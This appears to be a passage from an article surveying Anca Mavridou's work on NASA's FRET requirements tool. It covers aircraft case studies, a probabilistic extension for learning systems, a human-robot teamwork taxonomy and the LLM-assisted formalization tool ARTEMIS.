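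In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) took the requirements for all ten challenges from English to verification. A control engineer and a requirements expert wrote the requirements in FRETish and matched their variables to signals in the models. A verification expert ran the analysis through CoCoSim, an Ames tool that connects Simulink models to model checkers. The paper does not specify who filled which role, so Mavridou's share of the work is hard to tell beyond her being first author.

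The team formalized 69 of the 74 requirements. Of the other five, two remained unclear even to the control engineer, one was trivial and one concerned behaviour outside the model. The last had a condition that must persist for ten seconds, which FRETish could not yet express. Kind 2 accepted 64 requirements and found 23 valid and 23 invalid. Within the two-hour limit, it could not decide the other 18, including all four for a small neural network.

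Some of the 23 invalid results came from conflicting requirements, like the pair above, rather than bugs in the models. Others may come from simplifications, since Kind 2 cannot handle trigonometric functions and the team replaced them with bounds on their values. In one problem, this produced a violation in which the cosine of 0 was 0.

One violation pointed to a probable fault in a model. If the aircraft is banked by more than 30 degrees when the autopilot enters roll hold mode, the autopilot must set its reference angle to 30 degrees in the same direction. The team's first FRETish version treated the bank angle and the moment of engagement as one trigger. Using the simulator, they saw that this was not what they meant, and after another attempt they wrote "when in roll hold mode" as the scope and "immediately" as the timing. Kind 2 then found a run in which the aircraft was banked at −90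 degrees on entering the mode, but the reference was 0 instead of −30.

The bank angle had been zero one step earlier. The model was storing the angle from just before engagement, and the team concluded that the model was incomplete or wrong. They also proved a fourth version of the requirement, in which the reference equals the previous angle. This version describes what the model does but doesn't resolve the conflict with the original requirement. An earlier study by Nejati and colleagues had formalized the requirement by hand and left out the moment of engagement, which Mavridou and colleagues consider a misreading.

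For the complete aircraft, Kind 2 proved or disproved eight requirements on the roll autopilot in under a second each. It could not analyse the five that concerned the whole model, which contains circular dependencies between signals. The team also found a bug in Kind 2 that had at first kept it from detecting these dependencies.

The study used only seven of the 112 template keys, and three quarters of the formalizations had the simplest form, "the component shall always satisfy" a condition. The team had seen similar repetition in a NASA mission's requirements and began adding ready-made templates to FRET.

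### The Lift-Plus-Cruise aircraft

In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft* (2023), Pressburger, Katis and colleagues wrote FRETish requirements directly from diagrams of a concept aircraft that takes off and lands on rotors and cruises on its wings, because they had no English requirements to translate. The work took eight months part-time, in regular meetings with the control researchers. Mavridou is the last of the four authors, and the paper does not separate their contributions.

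The aircraft has four lift modes, from wing-borne through two mixed modes to thrust-borne. The team first wrote rules for changing mode, for example that a wing-borne aircraft at 90 knots or less becomes semi-wing-borne at the next step. These rules were realizable but still permitted dangerous behaviour. In FRET's example run, the aircraft went straight from wing-borne to thrust-borne flight at about 120 knots, because no rule covered the case where no change was due. The team added rules for staying in a mode and turned both kinds into templates, which produced 26 of the final 53 requirements.

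They then required the aircraft to go from 120 knots to thrust-borne flight within 10 steps, changing speed by at most 10 knots per step. This was unrealizable, but 11 steps were enough, because the aircraft needs 10 steps to slow to 20 knots and the mode changes one step later.

The team defined ground speed as airspeed plus wind and allowed winds of up to 30 knots. They expected a tailwind to keep the ground speed above the 20-knot limit, but the requirements were realizable because the aircraft could fly backwards through the air. When the team restricted the airspeed to zero or more, the requirements became unrealizable, even with 16 steps. With winds of at most 20 knots, they were realizable in 13 steps.

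FRET also rejected the specification when the team treated the selection of hover control as an outside input, because hover control might then never be selected. The team made the selection an output of the system instead, so the positive results assume that whoever or whatever flies the aircraft selects hover control when needed.

### Monitors, controllers, robots and tests

The team also turned three of the aircraft's requirements into runtime monitors, programs that check a running system and report violations. FRET exports the formulas to a tool called Ogma, which prepares them for Copilot, and Copilot generates C code that runs in a fixed amount of memory. In the flight simulator, a monitor that detected a violation kept reporting it even after the wind had dropped. The formula is true only if the requirement has held at every moment so far, so one violation makes it permanently false.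 The team added a reset button as a workaround.

The FRET team worked with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to connect FRET to PLCverif, CERN's verification tool for the controllers that run industrial equipment. *Automated Verification of Programmable Logic Controller Programs Against Structured Natural Language Requirements* (Ádám, López Miguel and colleagues, 2023), which Mavridou co-authored, describes this work.

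In 2024 she, Gricel Vazquez, Marie Farrell, Pressburger and Radu Calinescu published work on FRET requirements for robotic missions. *What Should I Verify?* (Farrell, 2024) names two of the patterns, "Avoidance" and "Visit With Reaction". *A Streamlined, Formal Approach to Requirements-Based Testing*, a 2025 paper that the bibliography site CSAuthors lists under Mavridou's name, covers the use of requirements to guide testing. Brat says that FRET can now generate test scenarios automatically.

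### Difficulties reported by users

Brat (2025) lists Lockheed, GE, Bosch and the Japanese space agency JAXA among the organizations on which FRET has had an impact, but does not describe how they used it. Academic users have published more detail. *FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes work with an industrial partner on an aircraft engine controller, in which the team turned 14 English requirements into 42 in FRETish. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) revisits that study and three others, on a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robotic arm that grasps space debris.

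They found FRETish generally intuitive and useful in conversations with engineers. But the language has no quantifiers, so they could not write "for every sensor" and had to rely on a naming convention. A change of mode is awkward to express, because "in mode X" describes a scope and FRET has no built-in variable for the current mode. They also had trouble attaching the generated checks to the engine's Simulink model, apparently because of the model's size. Users can link a requirement to a more general "parent", but FRET does not check that the two are logically related.

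In *Sharper Specs for Smarter Drones*, Sheridan, Becker and colleagues (2025) went through four versions of the requirements for an autonomous tilt-rotor drone. They too report that some requirements were difficult to formalize, and they propose improvements to FRET.

The FRET team has removed some limitations. In the Lockheed Martin study, FRETish could not express a variable's previous value or a condition that persists for a set time. By 2022, Mavridou's tutorial listed functions for both. The team later added a condition that applies whenever it is true, a need the team had noted in the aircraft study. Farrell and colleagues say their experience led directly to improvements, and believe the Simulink connection is one of them. In 2025 they still wanted quantifiers and a mode variable. Their judgement comes from outside NASA but is not fully independent, since Farrell has written papers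 with Mavridou, including the one on the inspection rover.

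## Requirements for systems that learn, and formalization with language models, 2023 to 2026

A design either meets or violates the requirements in the Lockheed Martin and Lift-Plus-Cruise studies. A neural network that interprets camera images is wrong some of the time, and engineers have to decide how often it may be wrong. In 2023 Mavridou began to publish on such requirements with Farrell, Schumann and Pressburger. In *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024) describe a growing desire and need for machine learning in safety- and mission-critical systems. They do not argue for keeping it out of these systems, but they say that software that learns may behave in unforeseen ways, which makes detailed requirements harder to write.

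The group's evidence includes 770 requirements from missions and industrial case studies that use AI components. The group analysed these by hand, replaced names and numbers with placeholders, and arrived at 14 patterns. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues counted 13 in a 2023 talk, *Probably FRET?*. In one pattern, the software must estimate a parameter to within ±X with Y% confidence. Others set an average value for a parameter, or require detecting a condition that makes some event probable. Most of the requirements the group collected use probabilities, often called accuracy or confidence.

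A requirement that includes a percentage can still be ambiguous. TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from camera images, for autonomous taxiing. The aircraft must stay within a set distance of the centre line 95% of the time. This could refer to the share of time it spends within that distance, or to the probability that it stays within it for a whole trip. An aircraft that strays for 3% of every trip meets the requirement in the first sense but not the second, because it never completes a trip without straying. The extension that the group later built for FRET can put a bound on the probability of completing a trip without straying, but not on a long-run share of time.

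R-RAV, a NASA Ames project, takes an approach similar to TaxiNet's, and its developers helped the group write requirements for the network itself. The network must output an angle between −90 and 90 degrees, reach separate minimum accuracies on its training and test data, and be robust to small changes in an image's pixels. Classic FRETish can express the limit on the angle. The other requirements are harder to express in it because a FRETish formula describes how a single run unfolds, while accuracy is a property of a whole data set and robustness compares the network's outputs for two nearly identical images. The robustness requirement also depends on deciding how large a change still counts as small.

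### Where the probability goes

A probabilistic requirement must hold with at least or at most a stated probability. The group's 2024 sketch of the extension includes this example for TaxiNet: "The aircraft shall with probability < 0.001 eventually satisfy turn > prescribedDegree." The new probability field comes between "shall" and the timing. Mavridou and six co-authors presented the full extension in December 2025.

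FRET translates these sentences into PCTL*, a temporal logic with an operator P for probabilities. The formula P≥0.9[F B], where F means "eventually", is true in a state if a run from that state has a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching B.

The position of the field decides what the probability covers. Take the requirement "if A, then with probability at least 0.9 eventually B". The bound could apply only to the response,

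P≥1[G(A → P≥0.9[F B])]

or to the whole sentence,

P≥0.9[G(A → F B)]

Suppose that A occurs on 5 of every 100 runs and that B never follows it. On the other 95 runs, "A → F B" is true at every moment because A is false. The whole sentence therefore holds with probability 0.95, and the system passes although it fails every time A occurs. With the bound on the response alone, the system does not pass, because the probability of B is 0 once A holds, and the outer P≥1 is false if such a state can be reached with positive probability. FRET puts the bound on the response for this reason.

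This choice is strict because the bound applies to every situation in which A holds, not to their average. If a detector catches 99.9% of obstacles in daylight and 98% in fog, and the model distinguishes the two, the detector fails a 99% requirement no matter how rare fog is.

Engineers also have to derive the conditional probability from the overall probability they care about. In their talk, Mavridou and colleagues describe a rover that must have less than a 1% chance of a collision during its mission and has a 5% chance of a certain error. They leave the derived bound as a placeholder, but if the rover can collide only after that error, the probability of a collision given the error must be below 0.01/0.05, or 20%.

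### From sentence to tested formula

Many probabilistic requirements in the research literature did not fit FRET's existing conditions, even with the new field. In classic FRETish, a condition triggers the response when it changes from false to true. The team added a "whenever" condition, which triggers the response at every moment it is true. Suppose a vehicle blocks the runway for 30 time steps and a detector must report it within 10. With the classic "upon" condition, the detector has a single deadline, 10 steps after the vehicle appears. With "whenever", a new 10-step deadline starts at each of the 30 steps. A detector that reports the vehicle once and then loses track of it can therefore satisfy the "upon" version and violate the "whenever" version.

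The additions raise the number of template keys, the combinations of field options that determine a formula, from 160 to 560. FRET still assembles each formula from pieces. One requirement for an aircraft reads, in simplified form: whenever there is an incursion, the detector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy *detected*. FRET builds it from the inside out:

- timing: F≤10 detected
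- probability: P>0.9999[F≤10 detected]
- condition: G(incursion → P>0.9999[F≤10 detected])

FRET then adds any scope, such as "in take-off mode", and wraps the result in P≥1. If the writer leaves the probability field empty, the inner bound is also P≥1.

To test the formulas, a program generates random Markov chains, models that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. The chains have no loops except at their final states, so the program can list every path, calculate the probabilities and determine whether a requirement should hold. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then evaluates the formula on the same chain, and the two results must agree. The team used more than 7,000 chains and covered all 560 keys.

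The tests found errors that the team had missed. In an early version, for example, the formulas for the scope "in a mode" imposed no constraint if the mode never ended. This happened because the team had used the keyword "optional" instead of "weak" in the intermediate language that FRET uses to build formulas. The team also proved that the translation always finishes and always produces a well-formed formula. The evidence that the formula has the intended meaning comes from the tests, not from this proof.

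### What the extension can express

The team collected 391 requirements and could write 334 of them, about 85%, in the extended FRETish.

| Source | Collected | Expressible |
|---|---|---|
| A 2008 survey of requirements from transport and defence | 133 | 108 |
| Papers that cite the survey | 199 | 175 |
| A public benchmark set for probabilistic verification | 38 | 30 |
| RTRC, a research centre of the aerospace company RTX | 21 | 21 |

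The team attributes 49 of the 57 failures to classic FRETish, which lacks the time intervals or combinations of temporal operators that these requirements need. For example, FRETish can state that something happens within 2 time units, but not that it happens between 0.5 and 2. The other eight requirements place one probability inside another in a way that the extension does not support. The 85% counts only requirements that PCTL* can express, because the team had already excluded those that need a different logic, such as requirements about long-run averages.

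RTRC's requirements concern a perception system for autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. The system combines conventional sensors with neural networks, some of which have a detector that flags images unlike the training data. A selector merges the estimates into one. Nineteen of the 21 requirements are probabilistic. The team and RTRC needed about 30 hours of discussion over several months to agree that the formalizations matched the intended meaning. RTRC's reviewers said the tool makes PCTL* accessible to engineers with little training in formal methods. They also warned that conditions and modes "require a deeper grasp of the semantics" than a beginner's intuition provides.

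RTRC then checked the formulas against a PRISM model of its system. Whether the results apply to the real system depends on whether the model's probabilities are right for the real networks.

Only 43 of the 560 template keys occur in the 334 requirements, and five keys account for 70% of the requirements. The "whenever" condition appears in 34 requirements. Scopes appear in only 14, and half of those come from RTRC, whose engineers were surprised that the literature uses modes so rarely. The team acknowledges that it had a single industrial partner, that the survey behind much of the collection dates from 2008, and that the collection may not support broad generalization.

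### Robots that work with people

FRET can formalize a requirement only after someone has thought of it. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist of what to consider for teams of people and robots. They extracted 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers and sorted them into six categories, including safety, decision support and human authority, with 21 subcategories. The taxonomy covered 412 of 448 requirements from 19 other sources. Five specialists also reviewed it.

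Farrell's group in Manchester applied both the taxonomy and the probabilistic extension to a robot that helps people dress. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) started with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis and ended with 117 distinct FRETish sentences, ten of them probabilistic. Farrell co-wrote the taxonomy and the extension, so this is not an independent trial, but the paper describes in detail what formalization leaves undecided.

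One source requirement states that the robot shall detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". On the advice of an expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory, the group set the probability of detection at 0.9 or more, which allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten. The group interpreted "timely" as 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. As Chakraborty and colleagues write, "a syntactically valid formal requirement is not necessarily a correct requirement." FRET requires the writer to choose a number but cannot determine which number is right.

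FRET's realizability check, which tests whether any system could meet a whole set of requirements, does not yet handle probabilities, so it removes them and analyses the rest of each sentence. Removing a high lower bound, such as 0.9, makes a requirement stricter, but removing an upper bound can reverse its meaning. Without its probability, the TaxiNet sentence quoted earlier would require the aircraft eventually to turn by more than the prescribed angle, which is what the writer wanted to prevent. A positive result for a set containing such sentences is therefore not evidence that the requirements are compatible.

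### ARTEMIS

The dressing study took ten weeks. Language models translate English into temporal logic much faster, but they make mistakes, and checking a formula can be as hard as writing it. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a tool that addresses both problems. Mavridou and Katis developed it with Daniel Mendoza and Caroline Trippel of Stanford University. The language model writes FRETish instead of logic, and FRET translates the FRETish into a formula using fixed rules. The user then judges examples of behaviour without having to read the formula.

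The running example is the autopilot requirement about latching a pull-up. The language model splits it into three parts: the circumstances in which it applies, "exceeding sensor limits", and "shall latch an autopilot pullup". When a part has more than one reading, the model proposes several FRETish fragments, such as "upon limit" and "whenever limit" for "exceeding sensor limits". The user confirms that the parts together omit nothing from the requirement and add nothing to it.

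ARTEMIS then shows the user short sequences of values over time, called traces, and asks whether the requirement allows each one. The traces deal with one part at a time. Those for the pull-up contain a single variable, which is on or off at each step.

FRETish defines meanings only for whole sentences, so ARTEMIS must find a separate formula for each fragment. For "at the next time point pullup" it uses X pullup, where X means "at the next step". To justify this, it looks for circumstances in which the short formula and the full one agree. In this example, they agree if the autopilot has not failed and the readings exceed their limits at the first step and never again. If the user rejects a trace that the short formula allows, ARTEMIS can safely discard every full candidate that contains the fragment.

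The pull-up part has nine candidates. LTLTalk, an earlier tool, compares two candidates at a time and may need eight traces to settle on one. ARTEMIS searches for a trace that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so that either answer removes about half of them. For a user who means "at the next time point", three answers are enough to identify the right candidate. Halving is not always possible. If no two candidates allow the same trace, rejecting a trace removes at most one candidate. The ARTEMIS paper argues that the fraction of possible sets with this property approaches zero as the number of candidates grows. But the sets a language model produces are not a random sample, so the measured results are better evidence.

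The team tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements:

| Subject | Requirements |
|---|---|
| A lung ventilator | 121 |
| Robots in the nuclear industry that explain themselves to people | 46 |
| An indoor positioning system from Thales | 22 |
| Two of the Lockheed Martin problems | 15 |
| Driving, robotics and electronics (the DeepSTL set) | 14 |

The language models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each method produced ten candidates per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a specification that experts considered plausible. The competing methods included direct prompts for temporal logic, tools that break the translation into steps, and models further trained on pairs of sentences and formulas.

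ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best competitor with Gemini, and 1.43 times with GPT-4.1. The advantage was generally larger on complex requirements. With GPT-4.1, ARTEMIS succeeded on 38% of the complex robot requirements and the best competitor on none. On the DeepSTL set, GPT-4.1 did no better with ARTEMIS than with the best competitor. The prompts for every method listed the variables to use, which human authors have to work out on their own. Both models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the size of the advantage may have changed.

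The evaluation measured validation effort with a program instead of people. The program accepted or rejected each trace according to a specification written by an expert, so it never made mistakes or gave inconsistent answers. Over all requirements, ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces than LTLTalk on average. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it needed 2.52 times fewer on average and up to 10.83 times fewer. The worst case was 11 traces for ARTEMIS and 93 for LTLTalk. Mendoza and colleagues treat the effort of confirming the initial split as negligible, but they did not measure it.

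For 31 of the 218 requirements, about 14%, Gemini failed to produce a plausible specification within 1,000 candidates. The team added the experts' specifications to the candidates before counting traces, so there was always a correct one for the simulated user to find. For any of these 31 requirements, a real user could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong specification or none. The team also notes that every requirement in the test has a plausible version in FRETish or a similar restricted language, and that some requirements in practice may not have one.

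Mavridou and her co-authors consider human validation mandatory in safety-critical work. When presenting the probabilistic extension, she and her colleagues also called tools such as FRET indispensable in fields that discourage or strictly regulate reliance on language models. She is one of three organizers of SpecOps, a workshop planned for October 2026 on using AI to write specifications and on specifying and verifying AI agents, according to the call for papers circulated in *Request to distribute* (Zi, 2026). Her 2026 publications also include a FRET tutorial and a paper that connects FRET to R2U2, a runtime monitor for systems with limited computing resources. The published version of ARTEMIS produces formulas without probabilities, so it cannot yet draft the probabilistic requirements that she and her colleagues found typical of software that learns.
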